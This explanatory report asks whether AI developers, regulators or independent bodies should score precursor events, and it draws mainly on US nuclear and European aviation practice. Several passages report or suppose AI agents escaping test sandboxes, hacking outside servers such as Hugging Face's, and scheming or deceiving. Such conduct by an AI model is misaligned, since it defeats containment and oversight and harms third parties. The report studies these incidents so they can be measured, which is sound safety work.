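# Who Should Score AI Precursor Events: Developers, Regulators or Independent Bodies

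## What is a precursor event, and what does scoring one involve?

A precursor event is an event or condition that caused no serious accident but would have been part of one if further safeguards had failed. Nuclear plants, airlines and chemical plants track these events because their worst accidents are too rare for anyone to learn much by counting them. A precursor score is a number or grade for how close an event came to a serious accident, how bad that accident would have been, or both. Developers of the most capable AI models now have precursor events too, but there is no settled rule on whether the developer, a government body or an auditor independent of both should score them. The choice matters because the scores could be used as evidence of how seriously a developer takes safety.

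A pan of oil catches fire in a kitchen while the cook is on the phone in another room. A flatmate puts the lid on, and only the pan is damaged. Afterwards they find that the smoke alarm's battery has been dead since the spring. The fire is a precursor event, and so is the dead battery, which removed a safeguard. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) divides reactor precursors in the same way, into initiators that start trouble and degradations that leave a plant less able to stop it.

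The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) defines a near miss as a sequence that needed only one more event to produce the accident, which makes it a particularly severe kind of precursor. The pan fire probably qualifies, but the battery on a day without a fire does not.

Writers on AI define precursor events more loosely. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method for finding hazards, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions or in a different environment. Almost any misbehaviour in a laboratory test fits that definition, because a test environment differs by design from the outside world. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count both near misses and harmful events as "incidents",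 and they found no consensus on the word's meaning as of July 2025. Such wide definitions make scoring more important.

In an AI version of this event, a developer sets an agent (a model that can run commands and use tools on its own) to attack a mock network inside a sealed test. The agent escapes through a hole in the seal, reaches a real company's server and starts trying passwords. An engineer notices the traffic and cuts the connection before any password works. The hole corresponds to the dead battery, the escape to the fire, and the engineer to the flatmate with the lid. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, with a worse outcome. According to a news account, *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, OpenAI had set models to carry out advanced exploitation as a test of their cyber capabilities, and the models went on to hack Hugging Face, a well-known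 AI company.

### The jobs around a score

At least seven jobs lie between an event and a change in practice, and the scorer, the person or body whose judgement determines the score, does only one of them. The terms "self-scoring" and "independent scoring" obscure this by suggesting that one body does everything. Two working arrangements show how the jobs can be divided. One is the American nuclear programme, described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The other is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected posts on the social network X in which users showed AI systems apparently scheming, that is, covertly pursuing goals their users or makers did not intend.

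| Job | What it settles | US nuclear power | *Scheming in the wild* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Whether anyone notices | Plant staff | Users of AI systems |
| Reporting | Whether word gets out | The licensee (the company licensed to run the plant) | The same users, by posting |
| Screening | Which reports deserve a score | A national laboratory under contract | A fast, cheap language model |
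| Scoring | The number or grade | An analyst at the regulator | A stronger language model |
| Checking | Whether someone else would agree | A second analyst and managers, then the licensee | Two human reviewers, on 52 sample posts |
| Publishing | Who learns of it | The regulator | The research team |
| Acting | What changes | The licensee and the regulator | Nobody in particular |

A failure at any one of these can waste good work at the others. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes how the crew of TWA Flight 514 misread their approach instructions near Washington in December 1974, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They noticed the mistake and reported it to their company, which warned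 all its pilots, but no channel carried the warning to other airlines.

Screening deserves more attention than it gets. The Academy's committee warns that if the bar for reporting is too high, people may never report the dangerous events that no one anticipated, and if it is too low, false alarms will swamp the system. *Scheming in the wild* started with nearly 3.4 million posts, kept 183,420 after the first screen, and ended with 698 separate incidents. It also excluded incidents that seemed to come from experiments rather than ordinary use. That rule is sensible for the paper's purpose, but under it an agent that escaped from a developer's test might never be scored.

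The organisation where the event happened scores it first, and someone outside the organisation may later score it again as a check. If the second scorer has the evidence but has not seen the first score, the check is called a blind re-scoring. This is a stronger check than re-scoring with the first score in view, because a scorer who knows that score may well drift towards it.

Whoever acts on the scores can affect the other jobs. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries and found that they seldom serve both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine have a reason not to report. A body that both scores events and penalises companies for them may therefore have fewer events to score.

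### Closeness and severity

Closeness is the chance that the event would have become an accident, and severity is how bad that accident would have been. Two events can be equally close to an accident but differ in severity. For example, a pan fire may be as likely to spread in an empty detached house as on the ground floor of a full apartment block, but the accident would be much worse in the apartment block. European aviation regulators use a scale that takes both into account, while the American nuclear score measures closeness to one outcome, damage to the reactor core.

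The actual outcome is a poor guide to either, though it is the one thing everyone can see. In 2011 the same earthquake and tsunami flooded two neighbouring Japanese nuclear sites. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi suffered core damage. At Fukushima Daini, as Wheatley and colleagues note, one of four external power lines survived, the operators handled the emergency outstandingly well, and the cores stayed intact. A scorer who went by outcome would record Daini as a success and miss how close it came to the same damage as Daiichi.

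Judging an event by a bad outcome is misleading too. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and part of the core melted. The American regulator gave the event a probability of 1 because the damage had occurred. Wheatley and colleagues object that the valve could have closed, so the same initial failure would not always have led to a melted core, and that the accident could also have been worse. By their argument, scoring the event by its outcome overstated how likely the accident was and understated how severe it could have been.

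Repetition makes the mistake harder to see. Foam had broken off the space shuttle's external tank and struck the orbiter in 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed, and each time the shuttle returned safely. The National Academy of Engineering calls such events inherently ambiguous because the strike is evidence of danger while the safe landing is evidence of safety. NASA's engineers and managers came to rely on the evidence of safety, until foam pierced the wing of *Columbia* and the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

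The agent that escapes from its test is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two agents escape and neither does any harm, the first because a monitor cut it off within a minute and the second because the server it reached happened to be switched off. Their entries in an incident log might be identical, even though a safeguard stopped the first agent and none was left to stop the second.

### Calculated scores and judged grades

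One way to score an event without relying on its outcome is to calculate how likely the other outcomes were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once the pan in the kitchen is alight, the chance that nobody comes in time is 1 in 5, the chance that a working alarm fails to sound is 1 in 50, and the chance that no neighbour notices the smoke is 1 in 10. If those chances are independent, the chance of a serious fire is 1/5 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 2,500. With a dead battery the alarm is certain to fail, so the chance rises to 1 in 50. The dead battery made a serious fire fifty times more likely, whether or not the flatmate happened to walk in.

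The nuclear score, the conditional core damage probability or CCDP, rests on the same arithmetic with a far larger tree of possibilities:

CCDP = Pr(core damage | the event that occurred)

Analysts take a model of the plant's accident sequences, mark as failed whatever actually failed, leave the other safeguards at their usual failure rates, and calculate the chance of core damage. For a condition with no initiating event, such as the dead battery on a quiet day, they calculate how much the condition raised that chance over the time it lasted.

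Scores of this kind have a unit, so they add up. Wheatley and colleagues show that the sum over all the precursors observed approximates the number of accidents one should have expected:

expected core damage accidents ≈ CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + CCDP₃ + …

Ten events that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an accident add up to 0.01 expected accidents. Dividing that sum by the years of reactor operation gives an accident frequency, which others can compare with the historical record or with a plant's own risk estimates.

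Such a model takes decades and many failures to build. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first American study, in which analysts reviewed about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They used generic diagrams that started from only four kinds of trouble, and took failure rates from the plants' own records. Analysts then revised the models repeatedly, and had 75 plant-specific ones for the 1994 events.

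Even so, scoring has always required judgement. Reviewers used their experience to decide which reports to analyse, and for 1990 they listed 28 scored precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked the necessary information. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the regulator's models did not capture 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Models can also understate risk by treating related failures as independent. If someone sleeps through a pan fire at 3 a.m., their neighbours are probably asleep too, so multiplying the two separate probabilities makes the kitchen look safer than it is.

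For frontier AI nobody has a tested model of accident sequences, so every score given to an AI event is of the other kind, a grade that the scorer picks from a written scale. The scales in use do not measure the same thing:

- IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has five warning levels. Level 1 is for signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and Level 2 takes in isolated incidents in production or several research findings that point the same way.
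- METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grades 44 incidents for overreach and for deception, in four tiers each. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, which comes nearest to closeness.
- *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These are grades of severity only.

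The wording of IST's levels allows more than one score for the escaped agent. It began inside a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but ended on a real company's server, which suggests a higher level. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the 2026 incidents at Level 2, citing a "concerning convergence of behaviors". That judgment seems reasonable, but a scorer who wanted a lower number could have argued for Level 1.

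*Scheming in the wild* offers a rare measurement of how much such choices vary. Two expert reviewers scored the 52 sample posts out of 9, and their agreement was 0.70 on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable for a new scale. It shows that two experts can read the scale in much the same way, but not that a 7 is closer to catastrophe than a 5. A post could score 5 because the behaviour was minor or because the evidence was thin, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the scores as a relative signal for choosing what to investigate, not an absolute measure of severity or likelihood. Grades also cannot be added together, so two Level 2 events are not equivalent to one Level 4 event.

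*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests a numerical loss-of-control score against how often AI systems fail in simulated scenarios, since nobody can safely observe real loss of control. This is a step towards a tested measure, but the failures are staged, and the score forecasts risk rather than measuring how close a particular escape came to disaster. To judge that, a scorer still has to decide which safeguards would probably have held, with no failure rates to consult.

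### Safety culture and the circularity problem

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals. The International Atomic Energy Agency developed the concept while analysing the Chernobyl disaster. Assessors usually examine a culture through surveys, interviews and written policies, all of which depend heavily on what people are willing to say. Precursor scores are attractive because they are based on what happened. If a developer's staff report that safety comes first, and the developer has few events and few close calls, that record seems to confirm what the staff say.

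Agreement between a staff survey and the event scores confirms very little if the developer produced both. Staff who are afraid to answer a survey honestly are likely to be afraid to report an escaped agent too, and managers in a hurry to release a model will find it easy to treat the escape as minor. A bad culture can therefore produce the same reassuring survey and low scores as a good one, and an outsider who sees the two results agree cannot tell which kind of company it is.

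In 1996 the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was notorious for intimidating or firing employees who raised safety concerns, so a short list of concerns from the plant then would have been a sign of fear. New leadership later set up ways for staff to speak up. When a plant reforms in this way, reports may rise as its culture improves. The Academy's committee thought that an encouraging culture and leadership may be among the few strong reasons to report when reporting is voluntary.

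Moving the scoring outside the developer partly removes the circularity, but the developer may still decide what the outside scorer sees. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Ranking the two named developers by these counts would make Anthropic look far worse than OpenAI, possibly only because Anthropic published more.

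## Why does the US nuclear regulator score precursors itself?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has scored precursors since 1979. The idea came from the Lewis Committee, which the NRC set up to independently evaluate the first large calculation of reactor risk, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. In 1978 the committee recommended making more use of what was happening at operating plants. It wanted analysts to apply the study's methods to precursors as they appeared, and other experts to review the results.

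The Three Mile Island accident made the recommendation urgent. According to Sattison, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident, when the pressing questions were how likely another accident was and how close other events had already come to one. A licensee could have answered these questions for its own plants but not for the whole industry, which was the early programme's main focus. Sattison thinks the timing did some harm, because the programme was rushed into focusing on how close each event had come to an accident rather than on which kinds of precursor kept recurring.

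The Rogovin Report, published in January 1980 from the NRC's special inquiry into the accident, concluded that both the utilities and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience across the industry. It described the utilities as having "the greatest direct stake in safe operations". The argument for scoring by the regulator was therefore practical and did not start from distrust of the utilities. The NRC could see every plant and compel each one to report.

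Separating the scoring from the regulator's other work became an explicit aim in 1998, when the commissioners moved the programme into the NRC's research office and instructed that the work "remain independent of licensing functions". The scorers still work for the NRC, but they are separate from the officials who decide what a plant may do, and who might not welcome a score suggesting that they had decided wrongly.

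### From a plant's report to a published score

Scoring usually starts with a licensee event report, which the law requires when a safety function fails or degrades, or when a plant departs from the terms of its NRC license. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, and the penalties for failing to report can be severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute".

Idaho National Laboratory screens each report against a list of criteria, and about 85% of reports go no further. A report goes forward if, for example, the reactor shut down and something else then went wrong, the plant lost its outside electricity, or a safety system could not do its job. It also goes forward if the licensee calculates the risk at one in a million or more, or if the reviewers judge that the event could have led to core damage.

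An NRC analyst reviews the remaining events. Sometimes a quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show an event was minor. If not, the analyst compares the NRC's own risk model of that plant with what happened, and changes the model where it cannot represent the event. The analyst first runs the model as if the crew could repair nothing, then adds the repairs and workarounds the crew could realistically have managed. Finally, the analyst checks the results for errors and tests how much they depend on doubtful assumptions.

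Analysts also look for other equipment that was out of service at the same time. Suppose an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it could not have worked since the previous test. If a second generator was down for maintenance on five days of that month, the plant had neither generator on those days. Analysts who assessed each generator separately would miss this overlap, which was the dangerous part.

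A second analyst and the branch chief, who are sometimes the same person, review every evaluation, including those below the threshold. Division managers review every score above the threshold, the draft goes to the NRC's regulation office and the relevant regional office, and the licensee then has 30 days to comment. After that, the NRC publishes the detailed analysis and sends it to the licensee to learn from.

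The Lewis Committee would probably consider this peer review, but everyone who reviews a score before publication works for either the NRC or the licensee. Outsiders can check the work only after publication, though they can do so in detail because the published analyses include the assumptions as well as the result.

### Thresholds, and the events of 2024

A failed or degraded part counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million over the time it was in that state. The NRC calls a precursor important at one in ten thousand and significant at one in a thousand, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list is the damaged reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, which scored six in a thousand.

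Scores can go much higher than that. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015), a critical account for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the room below the control room. The fire burned for more than six hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling equipment for one reactor. Workers used cable from the warehouse to power ordinary pumps, which kept the core covered with water. In 1982 the NRC estimated that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39% chance of damaging the core.

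Recent years have produced nothing similar. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), licensees filed 165 event reports in 2024, and 24 passed the first screen and yielded nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection at Waterford in Louisiana, where a diesel generator failed during a 24-hour test in October and the licensee filed no event report. Two of the ten results were still preliminary when the annual report was published in April 2025.

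The number of precursors depends partly on how the NRC counts them. One faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant accounts for two of the ten because it served two reactors and the NRC counts by reactor. The threshold for qualifying as a precursor can also differ between a failed part and a reactor shutdown.

When an event shuts down or disturbs a reactor, the NRC often sets the threshold above one in a million. It calculates the probability of core damage at that plant if the plant permanently lost both its normal supply of cooling water and its condenser while all its safety equipment still worked. If that probability is above one in a million, it becomes the plant's threshold. The NRC has used a rule of this kind since 1988 to keep ordinary shutdowns out of the count.

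This rule also applied to a second event at Waterford in 2024. On 21 March a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire badly damaged another transformer, so one set of safety equipment lost its outside power and a diesel generator took over. The valves controlling the water supply then switched to manual mode, and too much water flowed in. The reactor cooled and lost enough pressure to trigger an emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered before the emergency system injected any water.

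An NRC analyst calculated that the Waterford fire had a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 6 in a million. This was below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. In July, the first reactor at South Texas lost its outside power. The NRC calculated a CCDP of 4 in a million for that event, which was a precursor because a lower threshold applied.

Anyone who compared plants by counting precursors would therefore include the less dangerous of these two events and leave out the more dangerous one. Oddly, the rule also sets a higher threshold for plants that would cope worse with losing their cooling water and condenser, so a shutdown at one of those plants has to be more serious to count. The NRC prints the Waterford score and the reasoning in an appendix but leaves the event out of the totals and trends. The scores are a better basis for comparison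 than the number of precursors.

### What a licensee can change

The analyses of 1992 events were the first that licensees saw before publication. Under a 2006 procedure, the NRC sent licensees a draft for review only if the event scored at least one in ten thousand. Just two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 scored that high. Since 2024, the NRC has sent licensees the draft analysis of every precursor.

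A licensee has access to the NRC's model of its own plant, so it can rerun the analysis and see how the NRC got its number. It can point out that the NRC has misdescribed the event, misjudged how the operators responded, or overlooked equipment that would have helped. It doesn't have to reply, and if it doesn't, the NRC finalises the draft analysis after 30 days.

The standard of proof is fairly strict. Suppose a reactor shuts down while one of its backup water supplies is out of action, and the licensee says a separate standby system could have replaced it. The NRC credits that system only if the plant's safety documents or risk model include it, a procedure for using it existed at the time, and the operators had trained on it. The licensee must also supply a diagram and show that there would have been time to use the system without interfering with other repairs. The NRC gives no credit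 for equipment installed after the event.

The NRC can reject a licensee's corrections and does not need the licensee to agree to the final score. Licensees' comments can still push scores downward, because a licensee has a reason to argue that a score is too high, and nobody outside the NRC has the job of arguing that one is too low. The NRC does not send licensees its analyses of events that fell below the threshold, although it publishes the detailed ones.

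Licensees have more at stake in a separate system, the Significance Determination Process, which the NRC uses to score inspection findings. It scores performance deficiencies, meaning failings that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Each finding gets a colour, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page gives the risk that each colour stands for:

| Colour | Added chance of core damage |
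|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | 100 in a million or more |

A colour above Green can lead to further action against the licensee. A precursor score covers everything that was wrong at the time, whether or not anyone was at fault, so it does not imply that anyone is to blame.

The two systems also overlap. Since 2006, to avoid duplicate work, the precursor programme has accepted an inspection colour as its own result when the finding covers all the equipment that was out of action. Eight of the ten precursors of 2024 came from inspection findings. The annual report lists seven of those only as "White", which means only that the risk lay within a tenfold range. About half of all precursors over the past decade came from inspection findings, so a programme meant for learning takes many of its scores from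 a process in which a bad score has consequences for the licensee.

### The dispute over the Sequoyah generator

On 19 September 2023 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) began a scheduled 24-hour test of one of the four diesel generators that would power safety equipment at its Sequoyah plant if the plant lost outside electricity. Alarms sounded after about four and a half hours, and operators shut the generator down. An exhaust valve had fallen into a cylinder and damaged its wall, and the engine had lost cooling water.

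The first laboratory to examine the parts blamed a loose locknut, which suggested poor maintenance. In March 2024 the NRC told TVA in *Sequoyah, Units 1 and 2* (2024) that it had made a preliminary "greater-than-Green" finding over TVA's maintenance procedures. TVA, which had by then completed its own longer investigation, disagreed.

TVA replied on 2 May at a regulatory conference, which the NRC holds before it makes a final decision. TVA's slides, *1B Emergency Diesel Generator Regulatory Conference* (2024), attribute the failure to a fatigue crack in a small spring. According to TVA, the spring broke first, the damaged parts began to hammer against each other, and the vibration shook the locknut loose. The crack seemed to be older than the breakdown. The locknuts that the same team had fitted elsewhere on the engine were still tight, and nobody had heard the tapping noise that preceded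 a similar failure at Davis-Besse. TVA supported this account with a review by MPR, an engineering firm it had hired, whose consultant also sat on TVA's investigation team.

The NRC reviewed the evidence and concluded that there was no performance deficiency. It recorded a minor violation over maintenance instructions but could not directly link it to the breakdown. Inspectors assign colour ratings only to performance deficiencies, so they did not give this event one.

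The generator had still been broken, so the precursor programme scored the event from scratch. The results are in the NRC's *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator ‘1B’ During Testing* (2025), which also records the NRC's preliminary figures. These are the numbers for each reactor, in chances per million, with the colour that each would correspond to:

| Scorer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, preliminary | 27 (Yellow) | 21 (Yellow) |
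| TVA, May 2024 | 5.1 (White) | 0.9 (Green) |
| NRC, final precursor score, January 2025 | 12 (Yellow) | 4.5 (White) |

The comparison is slightly rough because the first two rows show increases in yearly accident frequency, while the last shows an increase in probability over the time the generator was unavailable. Even so, TVA's estimate for the second reactor was less than a twentieth of the NRC's preliminary one, although both came from qualified analysts examining the same broken engine.

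Much of the disagreement was about whether the other generators might have failed too. If a technician left a nut loose on one engine, the same technician may have left nuts loose on the others, and losing all the generators together is far more dangerous than losing one. A cracked spring is more likely to be an isolated failure, so TVA made no allowance for a shared cause in its main estimate. The question of who was to blame therefore also affected the score, even though a precursor score is not supposed to depend on blame. TVA also gave itself credit for pumping water from the fire-protection system and for two large backup generators.

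In its final analysis, the NRC reduced its allowance for a shared cause but did not eliminate it. Its analysts replaced a general failure rate with one specific to diesel generators, which cut the estimated chance of generators failing together by 11% to 41%, depending on how many failed. They then cut the chance of a failure spreading from one reactor's generators to the other's to a tenth, after finding that only ten of the 372 shared-cause failures in a database had crossed between reactors at about the same time. They also gave credit for the plant's backup equipment. The final scores were between TVA's figures and the NRC's preliminary ones.

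TVA gave the NRC its own risk evaluation on 15 February 2024, six days before NRC officials met to assess the finding, so none of the re-scoring was blind. The NRC had seen all of TVA's arguments by the time it set the final score, and that score was still well above TVA's. This is one case, but it suggests that a regulator with its own model can drop an accusation without accepting the company's view of the danger.

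The length of time the generator had been broken mattered at least as much as the cause. It had passed eight tests between January and August, but most lasted only two hours, and in an emergency it would have needed to run for 24. Working backwards from the breakdown, NRC analysts added up the hours of each run until they reached 24. This took them to 25 January, so they treated the generator as unable to do its job for 246 days, until repairs were finished on 29 September.

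TVA maintained that the generator had been operable until the day it failed. It had followed NRC guidance that a fault found in a test done on time is assumed to have started when it was discovered, unless there is firm evidence that it started earlier. TVA therefore filed no event report. Under the same assumption, the event would not have counted as a precursor, because the generator would have been out for only ten days, and the NRC calculated that any outage under 30 days would have put both reactors below the threshold.

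The final numbers are also less exact than they look. The NRC gives a range of 2 to 35 in a million for the first reactor and 0.7 to 13 in a million for the second, and the bottom of the second range is below the threshold for a precursor. The ranges cover uncertainty about failure rates but leave out some doubts about the model itself, such as its treatment of fires, which relies largely on a 1995 study.

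### What the regulator depends on licensees to supply

Sequoyah and the Waterford generator both entered the programme without an event report, because inspectors had taken them up. These cases suggest that inspectors catch some events that the reports miss. Sattison's description of compliance as "virtually absolute" may well be true of the duty to report as the rules define it, but the rules leave out some dangerous events, and a licensee can reasonably disagree with the NRC about which events the rules cover.

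Safety systems usually have two or more parallel sets of equipment, so that the system still works if one set fails. The NRC acknowledges that licensees do not normally file event reports when only one set fails, even though such failures can exceed the precursor threshold. It also acknowledges that its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low because the screening at the time discarded these failures. The NRC now learns of some of them from inspection reports and conversations with regional analysts. A regulator without inspectors on site would have to rely on each company's own view of what was worth reporting.

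The reports have also become much rarer. Lochbaum found 3,861 in 1981, 1,911 a decade later and 372 in 2001, and he attributes the fall mainly to the NRC raising the threshold for reporting. He calculates that 0.42% of the events examined between 1969 and 2005 were precursors, against 3.7% in the 2013 fiscal year. He attributes the higher share to the rules filtering out more trivial events in advance, not to plants becoming more dangerous. That is plausible, though the NRC's experience with single failures shows that an event can look trivial during screening and later prove significant.

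Although the NRC decides the score, its plant models also depend on licensees, and it would struggle to calculate a score without their data. Most of the models do not cover fires or floods inside the plant. When either might matter, the analyst makes a rough judgement from whatever is available, which may be the licensee's own risk model, figures from its applications to change its licence, or studies that licensees completed in the mid-1990s. At Sequoyah, the NRC suspected that its model understated one of the main fire scenarios. It did not correct the model because doing so was unlikely to raise the event to the "significant" level, but it plans to update the model using TVA's fire analysis.

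Slow scoring is another problem. Lochbaum compares the programme to "an appendix on a mannequin" because the plant and the industry have already fixed the problem or planned the fix by the time a score arrives. At Sequoyah, for example, TVA repaired the generator in ten days, and the NRC completed its score sixteen months after the breakdown. But faster scores can be incomplete. The NRC says its analysts now sometimes finish before a plant has reported other equipment that was out of action at the same time, and it does not redo a completed analysis. A slow score is of little use for deciding on repairs, but it can still be good evidence of how a plant has performed over the years, and for that purpose completeness matters more than speed.

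### Scores as evidence about the regulator

The NRC uses precursor scores to judge itself as well as the plants. The precursor programme's stated objectives include assessing how well the agency's existing programmes work and helping to meet a performance goal of preventing precursors of high safety significance. Because the NRC also sets the scores, it has some stake in low ones, as do other regulators that judge their own operations.

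In its 2024 annual report, the NRC notes that no group of precursors had become significantly more frequent over the past decade. It concludes that licensees are managing risk effectively and that its own oversight and licensing "remain effective". The finding about frequency is a fair reading of the data, but the conclusion is much too strong. The trend doesn't show whether precursors stayed level because the NRC oversees plants well, because licensees would have maintained the plants anyway, or because fewer failures reach the scorers.

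There are also too few serious events for a flat trend to be very informative. Two of the decade's 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so one more or one fewer event of that size would have changed the total a great deal. Emergency generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record, set from 1990 to 1992. The NRC mentions this increase but classes the generator failures as "No Trend", based on a statistical test over ten years.

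Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the method has changed. Until 1992 analysts used simplified calculations that may have exaggerated the risk of some events, and the screening rules of the 1970s and 1980s missed others. Sattison concluded in 2004 that the selection of events and the models had changed so much that it would be wrong to read overall risk trends from the programme's reports. The NRC thinks that safety has improved significantly since 1969, but it too warns that precursor data should be only one input to such a judgement. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), released on 16 June, extends the series by another year.

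## How does aviation divide scoring among companies, regulators and outside panels?

Aviation has no single scorer like the NRC. In the European Union, a company scores its own event, and a public authority then confirms or changes the score. In the United States, airlines, unions and government bodies pool many voluntary reports, but their main programmes do not score events on a common scale. In Britain, a panel of pilots and air traffic controllers rates near-collisions in the air.

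### European companies score first

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody dealt with them. The term includes both accidents and precursor events. Pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff must report the significant ones within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to pass the details to an authority. The authority is usually the national aviation regulator, but a state may instead appoint its accident investigators or another independent body. Companies certified by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report to EASA.

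The company's report must include a risk classification. The authority must review that classification, amend it if necessary and endorse it, so a company cannot keep a low score that the authority rejects. But the authority sees the company's score when it reviews the report, and an official with many reports to review may find it easiest to agree.

If the company finds a risk in its own analysis, it has 30 days to send the authority any preliminary results and planned fixes, and in principle three months to send the final results. The authority monitors the fixes and can require more. The regulation sets no deadline for the authority to endorse the score.

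The body that checks the score can therefore also make the company act on it, which could discourage reporting. To limit this effect, the regulation bars companies and authorities from using the reports to assign blame, and bars employers from penalising staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The preamble also asks states not to prosecute officials whose reasonable assessment of an event later proves wrong. Without that protection, officials would have a motive to grade every event as serious, in case one they had graded as minor was followed by an accident.

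### The European scale, applied to one event

Europe took almost nine years to put a common scale into use. The 2014 regulation called for one, and the European Commission and the member states had developed it by May 2017, but authorities did not have to apply it until January 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the method.

A score such as X3 has a letter for severity and a digit for closeness to an accident. To find the letter, the scorer picks the most likely type of accident from a list of ten, which includes collisions in the air, collisions on the runway and fires. The scorer then estimates how many people that accident could have killed, mainly from the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated area. The actual harm to the people on board does not affect the letter. X means more than 100 possible deaths, S means 20 to 100, M means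 2 to 19, I means one, and E means injuries only. A means there was no likelihood of an accident.

The digit runs from 0 to 9, and a lower digit means a closer call. The scale lists eight barriers in a fixed order and gives each a weight. The scorer identifies the barrier that stopped the event, ignores the ones before it, and decides which of the later ones would still have been in place. The digit is then half the total weight, rounded up:

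digit = ½ × (weight of the barrier that stopped the event + weights of the later barriers that remained)

Take an invented case. An airliner with 150 seats is about to land when a maintenance van drives onto the runway without permission. The controller does not see it. A ground radar alarm goes off, the controller tells the crew to abandon the landing, and they climb away. The likely accident is a runway collision that could have killed more than 100 people, so the letter is X. The barriers work out like this:

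| Barrier | Weight | In this case | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Comes before the alarm | 0 |
| 2. Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 | Comes before the alarm | 0 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | Comes before the alarm | 0 |
| 4. Awareness of the situation, and action on it | 2 | Comes before the alarm | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on them | 3 | Stopped the event | 3 |
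| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain: the crew might have seen the van | 1 |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain: the van might have cleared the runway in time | 1 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Does not apply to runway collisions | 0 |

The total is 5, so the digit is 3 and the score is X3. The scale colours X3 yellow, for elevated risk.

Suppose there was fog. A second scorer might assume that the crew could not have seen the van, which removes barrier 6 and reduces the total to 4. The score becomes X2, which is red, the colour for the highest risks. Both scorers agree on what happened and disagree only about whether the crew would have seen the van if the alarm had stayed silent. If the alarm had been out of order and the pilots had spotted the van at the last moment, the score would have been X1.

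The scale gives a barrier the same weight whether the scorer knows that it remained or only assumes so. Scorers may also assume that a barrier failed, and the regulation has no rule for choosing between the two assumptions when evidence is missing. A company can therefore get a lower-risk score by assuming that barriers remained, without misreporting any facts. The authority would have to question those assumptions to notice.

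Luck counts as a barrier, but only with a weight of 1. A similar entry would suit the case of the escaped AI agent whose target server happened to be switched off.

Unlike most grades, these scores can be added up, because the Commission assigns each one a number. Each step towards an accident multiplies the number by ten, so X3 is worth 1,000, X2 10,000 and X1 100,000. At the same digit, S is worth half as much as X, and M a tenth as much. An authority can use the totals to compare runway collisions with fires, for example. But the Commission chose these ratios, whereas the NRC calculates its probabilities from failure rates. One X1 and a hundred X3s both total 100,000, and they are equally worrying only if the factor of ten is about right.

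### Converting company scores

Pelchen-Medwed (2023) points out in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for EASA, that only authorities are required to use the European scale. Companies may keep using their own methods, and many airlines use the event risk classification developed by Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), an industry working group.

The ARMS scale has two questions: what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers were. Each question has four possible answers, and a grid converts the pair of answers into a number from 1 to 2,500. An event that could have been catastrophic gets 50 if the remaining barriers were effective and 2,500 if they were not.

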